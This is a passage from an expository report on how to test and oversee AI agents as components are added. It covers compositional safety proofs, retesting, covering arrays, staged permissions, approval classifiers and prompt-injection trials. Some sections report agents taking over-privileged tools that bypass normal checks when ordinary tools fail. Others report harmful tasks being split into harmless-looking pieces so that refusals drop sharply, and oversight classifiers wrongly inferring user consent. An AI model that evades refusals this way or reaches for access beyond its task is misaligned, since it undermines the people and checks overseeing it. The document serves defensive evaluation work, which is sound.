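This standard is demanding because Leveson's "whole" includes the people who operate a system and the managers who put pressure on them. For the office assistant, it would include the employee who approves its messages. Even with all the software in place, a laboratory test in which a researcher carefully approves ten drafts is weak evidence of how an employee will review the two-hundredth draft of the day.

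*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known version of this argument about language models. Its main example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline that links to a harmful page. The model never sees that page, so it can't tell the criminal's request from a legitimate one, and it could be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write emails at all.

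Some experimental evidence supports this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites work by Kothamasu and colleagues, who split harmful tasks into harmless-looking pieces and ran each piece in a separate session. The refusal rate was 88.3% to 96.4% for the complete tasks and 5.5% to 16.6% for the split ones.

The phishing example supports only limited conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate misuse, and say their argument is weaker for accidents and prompt injection, which matter most for the office assistant. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any context. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

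More importantly, although the example shows that testing the model is not enough, it doesn't show that testing the complete agent is enough. The phishing page belongs to the criminal, so the developer's tests of the agent won't include it either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend putting most defences against misuse outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

### Spera's theorem

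Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the argument a mathematical form. It starts with a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule states that an agent with certain capabilities also gains another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach from A:

1. Start with C₀ = A.
2. Find every rule whose required capabilities are all in Cᵢ, and add what those rules produce. The result is Cᵢ₊₁.
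3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new. The final set is cl(A).

A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

The office assistant might have three rules. Reading mail gives it private text, fetching web pages lets it send requests to outside sites, and private text and outside requests together make a leak possible. If the assistant starts with mail and web access, the first round adds private text and outside requests, and the second adds the possible leak. If it starts with mail alone, the first round adds private text and the process stops.

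For the theorem, Spera needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The single rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₂.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₁.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

So two safe sets can have an unsafe union, but only if some rule needs more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, any chain of rules leading to f would start from a single capability, and whichever set had it would already be unsafe on its own.

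Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians and computer scientists have studied rules of this form since at least the 1970s, and security researchers have long known that attackers can combine permissions to gain more access than anyone intended. Spera claims the application to agents as new, along with methods for auditing them. One of the added theorems is wrong. It implies that two capabilities never add more to the closure together than the sum of what each adds alone, but in the three-capability example, u₁ and u₂ add one item each alone and three together. The main theorem doesn't depend on this mistake.

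### How much the theorem supports

The theorem is a decisive objection to approving parts one at a time, but it's much weaker support for testing only the complete agent, because Spera's method never runs an agent. It uses the list of parts and rules to work out what the combination can reach, much as Schneider and colleagues' program merges the policies of several tools. If the rules are complete and correct, the dangerous combinations can be found without testing the complete agent.

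The better argument for testing the whole agent is that the list will be incomplete. Adding a tool to a real agent can take abilities away, whereas in Spera's framework an extra capability can only add to what the agent can reach. In Paturi and colleagues' experiment, models failed easy questions because an irrelevant tool was available. Removing a component can also do harm. An assistant without memory would forget an instruction never to discuss prices with outsiders. Because of these effects, a company can't approve all 32 configurations of the office assistant just because it passed with all five additions, as it could if Spera's framework held for real agents. A developer would be unlikely to write down either effect as a rule beforehand, but could see both by running the agent.

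The closure also treats everything an agent can reach as something it does. This assumption is sensible for a determined attacker, who needs only one route, but it is a poor guide to accidents. Two assistants with the same tools have the same closure, even if one leaks private mail every day and the other never does. The theorem shows that a failure is possible, but measuring how often combinations cause harm requires experiments that run the agent.

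Spera provides some data on how common joint rules are, drawn from 900 *trajectories* (records of the steps in a task) in two public benchmarks. At least one step needed several capabilities together in 42.6% of the trajectories, with 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench. Joint dependencies therefore occur in benchmark tasks as well as in theory.

The figure reflects the ordinary dependencies that make tools useful, not unsafe behaviour. In Spera's travel-booking illustration, the agent needs the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. Both benchmarks concentrate on tasks with several tools, so the share in everyday use may well be lower. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with each other, but the planned replications on two other benchmarks were still pending. Spera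 also has a provisional patent on the method.

### No perfect list of approved parts

A cleverer test of the parts can't fully get around Spera's theorem, because Franco and Gershenson prove that no such test can be exact. Suppose there are senders and receivers, each with a number. A sender only sends its number. A receiver runs a dangerous program if the number it receives matches its own, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match.

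No one could make a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, and so are sender 2 and receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. The list would then include both sender 1 and receiver 1, which are dangerous together.

A cautious list could still leave out every receiver, which would prevent all the dangerous pairs but also many safe ones. Restrictiveness works this way, and so does Schneider and colleagues' policy program. People who check only the parts must either let some dangerous combinations through or give up some safe ones. For an assistant that handles confidential mail, giving up some safe combinations may be a good choice.

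Franco and Gershenson's results are no kinder to people who test only the whole. They consider a tester who can give an agent any context and see what it does, but can't look inside. If a context has room for L items, each with B + 1 possible values, then in the worst case the tester needs to examine

(B + 1)^L + L − 1

contexts to be certain that the agent is safe. For ten items with ten possible values each, that is 10^10 + 9, or just over ten billion. If the tester skips even one of the contexts that the agent reaches, an agent that is otherwise identical could do something dangerous there. Reading the agent's full description doesn't solve the problem, because in the worst case no efficient method is known for that either.

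This result concerns certainty, and it concerns agents constructed to be as hard to test as possible. Real agents probably behave similarly in similar situations, so a sample of tests can still provide useful evidence, though only statistical evidence. A test of the complete agent includes the interactions that component tests leave out, but only in the situations that the tester tries.

### A complete agent doesn't stay complete

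The practical objection is that the complete agent keeps changing. A company that adds a tool every month has a new agent every month, so last month's test was of a different one. If the assistant leaks in one run out of fifty in some situation, the company needs 149 runs of that situation for a 95% chance of seeing a leak (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95). Testing 100 situations takes 14,900 runs. Running those tests after each of the five additions takes 74,500, so a developer under pressure to release will be tempted to skip some.

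The Mars Polar Lander is an example of a system that was changed after a test and not retested. Spaceflight Now reports that Lockheed Martin tested the landing gear at full scale before launch, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly and produced no signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. When they later tested a similar lander, the sensors gave a false touchdown signal in four out of five trials, so even one repeat would probably have revealed the fault. Leveson describes a similar lapse before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when NASA introduced a new putty and new leak checks without adequately verifying that the joints were still safe.

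Supporters of whole-agent testing can fairly reply that when a test goes out of date, developers should repeat it rather than rely on component tests. Component tests also go out of date, because each new tool changes the model's input.

Some of the analysis also takes little computation to update. In Spera's framework, a new rule changes nothing if the agent can't reach all the capabilities the rule requires. Otherwise, the program can continue from the old closure. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), extends these updates to the wider map of what an agent could safely acquire next. But the updates cover only the written rules, so they can't replace new runs of the agent.

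NASA concluded that engineers should rerun tests after any revision to hardware or software unless they have a clear reason not to. Engineers often have such a reason with ordinary equipment, but one is harder to find for the office assistant.

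## The case for retesting after every addition

Developers retest after every addition to avoid gaps like the untested wiring fix on the Mars Polar Lander. They also have a practical reason to retest the office assistant, because employees use it at every stage and a test of the finished agent comes months after they have started relying on the unfinished one.

### The procedure

1. Write a set of safety tests and freeze it.
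2. Run the tests on the current version, with repeats, and record the unsafe action rate, the share of trials in which the agent takes a harmful action.
3. Add one component or widen one permission, and change nothing else.
4. Run the same tests again and record the difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the agent is complete.
6. Go through the additions again in a different order.

Retesting after every addition helps engineers link a change in behaviour to its cause, as Myers's incremental testing does for ordinary software. Researchers have applied this procedure to a web agent. If the finished assistant leaks confidential mail in 12% of trials, any of the five additions might be responsible. But if the rate was 3% just before the company let the assistant send mail unsupervised, engineers would suspect that permission.

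Anthropic's engineers didn't have this information when users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026. Three changes had reached different groups of users on different schedules, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". One change was an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. Retesting might not have been enough, though, because Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

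Freezing the tests makes results comparable, but an addition that looks harmless on one set of frozen tests could look dangerous on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

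A frozen test set also becomes incomplete as the agent grows. Tests with malicious web pages make sense only from stage 3, when the assistant can fetch pages. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core of tests for comparisons and write extra ones for each new tool. Engineers also have to keep the tests out of the agent's memory. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of the agent's memory file contained the file names of 13 of the 17 tasks used to compare versions.

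Step 3 also requires the model to stay the same. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider updated the model without notice. If engineers can't pin the model version, they can rerun the old configuration alongside the new one.

With ordinary software, engineers can often save time by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that engineers can't tell from a change to an agent which test questions it affects. It instead proposes estimating the full score from a partial run and past results. That works for tracking an average, but the experiments didn't directly measure whether it catches regressions.

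### Why the order matters

Attribution gets harder when two additions affect each other. Suppose the office assistant can already read mail, and the company plans to add web fetching (A) and permission to send mail without asking (B). The unsafe action rates, which are invented, are:

| Configuration | Symbol | Unsafe action rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | f(none) | 1% |
| Web fetching only | f(A) | 3% |
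| Unsupervised sending only | f(B) | 4% |
| Both | f(AB) | 12% |

If the company adds web fetching first, the rate rises by 2 points, then by another 9 when it adds unsupervised sending. In the opposite order, unsupervised sending raises the rate by 3 points and web fetching by 8. Whichever addition comes last appears to cause most of the increase, so the procedure includes another pass in a different order.

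The *interaction contrast* measures the part of the combined effect that the separate effects don't add up to:

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none) = 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 percentage points.

If the effects added up, the rate with both additions would be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6%. It is 12%, so the interaction effect is 6 percentage points. An interaction effect of zero would mean that each addition changes the rate by the same amount whether it comes first or second. A negative effect would mean that the combination is less harmful than the separate effects suggest.

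Whether the two additions interact depends on the scale. Measured in ratios, the same data show no interaction, because web fetching triples the original 1% leak rate, unsupervised sending quadruples it, and both together raise it to 12% (1% × 3 × 4). Percentage points are probably more useful to a company deciding whether to release the assistant, because they correspond to the number of extra leaks.

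Changes also interact in practice. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI wrote that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. Those were changes to the model, but the model can also interact with the scaffold. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that a model upgrade improved one coding agent more than twice as much as it improved the others, and that the agents' ranking reversed between models.

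The company's six-stage plan can't provide the contrast because it includes no test of unsupervised sending without web fetching. It tests the assistant with neither addition, then with web fetching, and eventually with both.

### How many trials it takes

If the assistant's true unsafe action rate is 10%, it has about a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). By the usual 95% standard, 30 clean trials therefore rule out only rates above roughly 10%.

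Comparing two versions takes many more. If their true rates are p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of trials per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate requires n = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430 trials per configuration. Testing all 32 configurations of the office assistant at this precision takes nearly 14,000 trials.

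An interaction is harder to measure because the contrast combines the errors of four estimates. Detecting the 6-point contrast in the example takes about 400 trials in each of the four configurations, or 1,600 in total. If both additions together gave a rate of 9% instead of 12%, the contrast would be 3 points and each configuration would need nearly 1,400 trials.

Small differences are also hard to detect in experiments on ability. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of their 500-task benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined the margins that nine papers reported between methods for improving agents automatically. Depending on the benchmark, reliably identifying the median margin of 3.4 points takes 5 to 23 independent runs per method, and identifying a margin of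 1.2 points takes 33 to 181.

Without repeat runs, a test can show an effect that isn't real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a change appeared to raise the score on one task by 0.300. In several repeat runs, both configurations scored 0.800 every time.

Whether 14,000 trials is too many depends mainly on the price of a trial. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would make the total at least $70,000. But Bhardwaj's own experiments, on simpler tasks, cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about 3 cents each. At that price, the company would pay about $420.

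The company can also use *sequential testing*, in which the tester reviews the evidence as it accumulates and stops once it is strong enough for a verdict. This reduced the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. Thirty clean trials would be inconclusive if the company's limit were 5%, although a busy team might well record them as a pass.

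Even careful testing at each step can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose the assistant starts with an unsafe action rate of 5%, and each of the five additions raises it by 2 points. Detecting the first increase takes about 2,200 trials per version, so a company that runs 430 will probably miss it. The finished assistant's rate will be 15%, and about 140 trials each of the original and finished versions would be enough to detect the difference. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

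### Six configurations instead of 1,024

Developers can learn something about every pair of components without testing every configuration. A *covering array* for pairs is a list of configurations in which each pair appears in all four possible settings: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Ten on/off components have 1,024 configurations, and *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) explains why the smallest covering array for their pairs has six.

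One of the six configurations has every component off. Each component is on in exactly three of the other five, and no two components are on in the same three. There are ten ways to choose three configurations from five, so ten components fit.

Any two components are on together at least once, because two sets of three configurations chosen from five must overlap. Each is also on at least once without the other, because the two sets differ. The configuration with everything off covers the remaining case, where both components are off.

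The office assistant has only five additions, but it also needs six configurations. One possible set is:

| Configuration | Mail | Web | Memory | Planning | Unsupervised sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | On | On | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | On | Off | On | Off | On |
| 5 | Off | On | Off | On | On |
| 6 | Off | Off | On | On | On |

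The company's six stages are also six configurations, but they cover less than the covering array does. The five additions form ten pairs, and each pair has four on/off settings, for 40 in total. The stages miss ten of these, such as web access without mail, because they never include a later addition without the earlier ones. The covering array includes all 40 but leaves out the complete assistant, so the company should add that as a seventh configuration. At 430 trials each, the seven take about 3,000 trials, compared with nearly 14,000 for all 32 possible configurations.

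A covering array is good for finding failures but less useful for explaining them. If configuration 4 leaks mail, the cause could be mail access, memory, unsupervised sending or some combination. To estimate their separate effects, researchers can use a *factorial experiment*, which runs all the combinations or a carefully chosen fraction of them.

Ho and colleagues tested a coding agent that prepares scientific simulations. They had four possible additions: a search tool, a memory file, a checking tool the agent could use while working, and an automatic check before it finished. Of the 16 possible configurations, they tested the eight with an even number of additions. Each addition was on in four of these and off in the other four, so they could compare the average scores with and without it. The search tool lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other three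 each changed it by 0.011 or less. The researchers measured the quality of the agent's work, not its safety, and ran each configuration only three times.

This design cannot separate some interactions, because whenever two of the additions had the same setting, so did the other two. An apparent interaction between search and memory could therefore be one between the two checks. Separating them requires more configurations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), for example, used all 32 combinations of five components.

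### How many conditions cause a failure?

Testing every pair is enough only if no failure needs three or more conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, looked for evidence on this in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. They counted how many conditions had to hold for each failure to occur. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. They also compared their results with earlier data on medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give the percentages:

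| Conditions needed | Medical devices | NASA system | Web server | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 68% | 42% | 29% |
| Two or fewer | 97% | 93% | 70% | 76% |
| Three or fewer | 99% | 98% | 89% | 95% |
| Four or fewer | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Six or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure depended on more than six conditions, and most depended on one or two. Pairwise testing would still have missed 30% of the server's failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that covering all combinations of four to six settings provides very strong assurance for software, though it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

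These figures may not carry over to agents. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, and that it relies on inputs with few distinct values. An agent's components can be on or off, but its emails can contain any text, and what it reads at one step affects the next. A leak might require mail access, web access, a particular wording and something the agent saved last week. A covering array for the components includes only the first two conditions.

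*Practical Combinatorial Testing* suggests that failures in ordinary software may involve few conditions because the code checks few variables at a time. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 94% involved only one or two variables. A language model has no equivalent decision points. Its output depends on its whole context, so this explanation gives little reason to expect the same pattern in agents.

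The original data may also be biased towards simple failures. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions behind the failure, and complicated failures are probably harder to document. Agents vary between runs, so a single test may pass even when it includes the conditions that can cause a failure.

Covering arrays still keep the number of configurations to test small. The lethal trifecta involves three properties, which may come from three separate tools, so a security test needs to cover more than pairs of components. According to Lawrence and colleagues, 12 configurations cover every setting of any three out of ten components, and 24 cover every setting of any four. Those 24 make a much better test than the 11 configurations a company would get by adding ten components in one fixed order.

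### Adding parts and removing them

Researchers often remove components one at a time from a finished system instead of adding them, a method called *ablation*. This can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same component.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, used both methods on a guard, a program that decides whether an agent may carry out a request. The guard consults a memory of past attacks. Its F1 score combines the percentage of harmful tasks it blocks with the percentage of harmless tasks it allows, so it can't do well by refusing everything. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, the guard's results changed as they added its parts:

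| Version | Harmful tasks allowed | Harmless tasks refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without memory | 36.2% | 14.3% | 71.5 |
| + examples of past requests | 30.3% | 12.7% | 75.9 |
| + structured records of attacks | 18.7% | 27.3% | 76.1 |
| + criteria for blocking and allowing | 20.8% | 29.3% | 73.9 |
| + learning from harmful and harmless pairs | 22.3% | 13.2% | 81.2 |
| + relevance check on the records | 21.7% | 14.0% | 81.3 |

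Adding the criteria made the guard worse on both measures, and F1 fell by 2.2 points. The next addition raised F1 by 7.3 points. Choi and colleagues explain that each record now had a place for describing harmless requests, but the guard had little to put there until it learned from paired harmful and harmless requests. They regard the two additions as one mechanism introduced in two steps.

The criteria lowered the score when they were added without paired learning. They became useful once the guard also had paired learning, and F1 fell by 3.0 points when Choi and colleagues removed them from the finished guard. A developer who rejected every addition that lowered the score would have discarded the criteria.

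Neither method gives the full interaction contrast, because the additions never produced a guard with paired learning but no criteria, and the removals never produced one with neither. Combining the two changes suggests a contrast of about 3.0 − (−2.2) = 5.2 points, but this figure is rough because the experiments used different builds of the guard.

The dip may be partly chance, since the results for these versions have no margins of error. It also didn't appear on HarmBench, a benchmark for models rather than agents, where the criteria raised F1 by 1.6 points. These scores measure a guard's performance, not an agent's unsafe action rate.

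The choice of measure also matters. Removing the criteria from the finished guard reduced the share of harmful tasks it allowed from 25.9% to 19.4%, but raised the share of harmless tasks it refused from 6.3% to 20.5%. A company that counted only the harmful tasks allowed would have concluded that the guard was better without the criteria.

Ablation can also make necessary safeguards look useless. If two safeguards each stop the same leak, removing either one changes nothing, and a developer might conclude that neither is needed. Ablation requires a finished agent, so it comes too late for a company that releases every stage. If the office assistant had a similar dip at stage 4, employees would be using the worse version until stage 5 was ready.

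## The case for widening permissions gradually in real use

A test set contains only the situations that somebody thought to include, however often engineers rerun it. People who favour gradual widening would therefore let employees use the office assistant early, with permissions too narrow for it to do much damage, and add more as it builds a track record.

OpenAI's experience supports widening permissions gradually in real use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When staff began to use it on a limited scale, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

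### Driving licences and staged releases

Many countries license new drivers in stages. Learners first drive with an experienced adult in the car, then alone with limits, such as no late-night driving, and finally without those limits. New drivers therefore make their early mistakes where mistakes do the least harm.

The comparison between agents and new drivers is weaker than it looks, because drivers improve with practice, while an agent's model doesn't learn from the emails it drafts unless the developer retrains it or gives it memory. Without either change, the company learns more about the assistant from a year of narrow use, but the assistant doesn't improve.

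Software companies release new versions in stages too. They might give a new version to 1% of users, compare crashes and complaints with the old one, and then expand to 10% and eventually everyone, switching the first users back if something goes wrong. The early evidence carries over well because everyone eventually gets the same program that the first users tried. Evidence gathered before an assistant gets a new permission doesn't carry over as well, because an assistant that may now send mail unsupervised, for example, is a new configuration that nobody has used yet. A cautious company would combine the two methods and give each new permission to five employees before extending it to five hundred.

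OpenAI now has formal stages for its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, the model trains without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff use adds alignment tests and close monitoring. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

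These stages apply to a whole model, but the office assistant needs a decision about each tool. A required review would still be useful, because somebody would have to decide that the evidence is good enough.

### From read-only access to acting alone

The narrowest useful permission is read-only access. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents such as OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocks all outgoing connections by default. An operator can then allow read-only access to a single web address, or let only one program reach it. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that each permitted address is still a possible route for stolen data, as the office assistant's web fetcher was at stage 3.

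If a person must approve each action, the agent can propose actions it isn't allowed to take alone. This is the most informative arrangement for a company considering whether to let the agent act without approval. An assistant that writes messages, for example, will draft roughly the ones it would otherwise send, so the company can see from the drafts employees reject how often it would have gone wrong.

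An *allowlist* names actions or destinations that need no approval. It can grow without anyone deliberately deciding to expand it. When an agent in NemoClaw tries to reach an unlisted address, the software blocks the request and asks the operator. If the operator agrees, the permission lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. NVIDIA advises operators who keep approving the same address to add it to the standard policy, with limits on which programs may use it and for what. This is sensible, but repeated approval shows only that the agent often needs the address, not that access is safe.

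Automatic approval of low-risk actions goes further. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's coding agent sorts its actions:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow allow rules.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions and lets the user review the changes.
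- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a second model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could wrongly sway its decision, or the tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking a person.

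Logging and rollback give the agent no extra freedom, but they make it easier to justify some. With a log, the company can find harm that nobody noticed at the time, and with rollback it can reverse part of it. The following evidence would be a reasonable minimum for the office assistant:

| Mechanism | What the assistant may do | Evidence for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Read mail and answer questions | Correct answers on real mail, and no attempt to follow instructions planted in test messages |
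| Approval before each action | Propose messages for an employee to send | Few rejected drafts, and employees who catch most of the bad drafts that the company plants |
| Allowlist | Send unasked to named colleagues | A careful audit of a random sample finds no leaks |
| Sandbox | Act freely on copies of real data | Deliberate attempts to get out fail, and the agent's actions would have been acceptable on the real system |
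| Automatic approval | Send whatever a classifier allows | A low miss rate on known harmful actions, measured again after each change of model |
| Logging | No change | Staff can reconstruct a past task from the log alone |
| Rollback | No change | In a drill, staff restore the earlier state before anyone relies on the wrong one |

The planted drafts may seem excessive, but without them an approval record is very hard to interpret.

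### How closely people check

A high approval rate could mean that the agent makes sensible requests or that nobody is reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected far more of the agent's plans (39%). But most individual commands are probably harmless, and a plan contains more to disagree with, so these figures alone don't prove that users are careless.

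An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

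The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. Using both checks would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

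In the March tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 harmful actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of the new one. A company that widens permissions because of past approvals could make the same mistake.

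Many people have already stopped checking each action an agent takes. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share rises with experience. So users are widening permissions gradually, but they rely mostly on impressions. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on their trust in it, the apparent risk, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025)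 found that people grant significantly less permission after an agent makes a mistake, which is sensible but only works for mistakes they notice.

Asking people for approval less often might make them more attentive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three arrangements on the same simulated day. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant that tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that a reviewing model referred to them. The third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

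| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The standing-rules group did worst. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Selection explains some of this, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category got no requests about it. But even with those automatic refusals included, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. The difference from the model-review group was also not statistically reliable after correction for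 multiple comparisons. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the hope that fewer requests will lead to better decisions.

### Agents with more power than the task needs

Yan held the assistant's actions fixed and varied how people controlled them. In a similar test of prompt injection, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents in different permission modes. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks off, and none succeeded in auto mode.

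The reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference between the models was even larger. The same permission can be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another, so if the office assistant's model is replaced, it should go back to narrower permissions until it has a new record. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the 5.83% figure may have changed.

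Spare permissions can also do harm when nobody is attacking. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 tasks with six tools each, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were ordinary tools and three had more power than the task needed. In one task, the agent has to record an employee's new manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error.

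Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before they had tried all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in about 10%, usually after trying one or two ordinary tools. It chose a powerful tool first five times, after one ordinary tool 13 times, and after two ordinary tools 35 times. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce this behavior. After such training, one small model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%, although both became much better at refusing.

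A model needs to be told which tools are weaker before it can favor them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label to each tool specification, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran the same tasks on eight models. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed that use. The agent would try all three ordinary tools once and then use a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

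Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry before trying a more powerful one. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. For comparison, Parkinson and colleagues tried labels that gave only each tool's response time. These raised DeepSeek-v3.2's premature use of powerful tools from 18.6% to 30.7%, so even an irrelevant note in a tool specification can affect how an agent uses its permissions.

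The benchmark makes tools fail far more often than they usually would. When nothing failed, two of the smaller models used powerful tools in only 6% to 8% of tasks, but with failures they used them prematurely in 57% and 63%. A record of good behavior can therefore mislead if few tools failed during that period. The office assistant could behave well for months while the mail server is working, then use an administrator's tool on the day the server goes down.

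*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference when agents choose between *skills*, installable packages of instructions that give an agent new abilities. Ten models failed to pick a suitably narrow skill for 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always because they chose one with more privilege than necessary. The models only named a skill, and nobody had told them to prefer the narrowest, so the figures describe their default choices rather than actual harm. They are still a good reason not to grant a permission just in case the agent needs it.

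### What a clean record is worth

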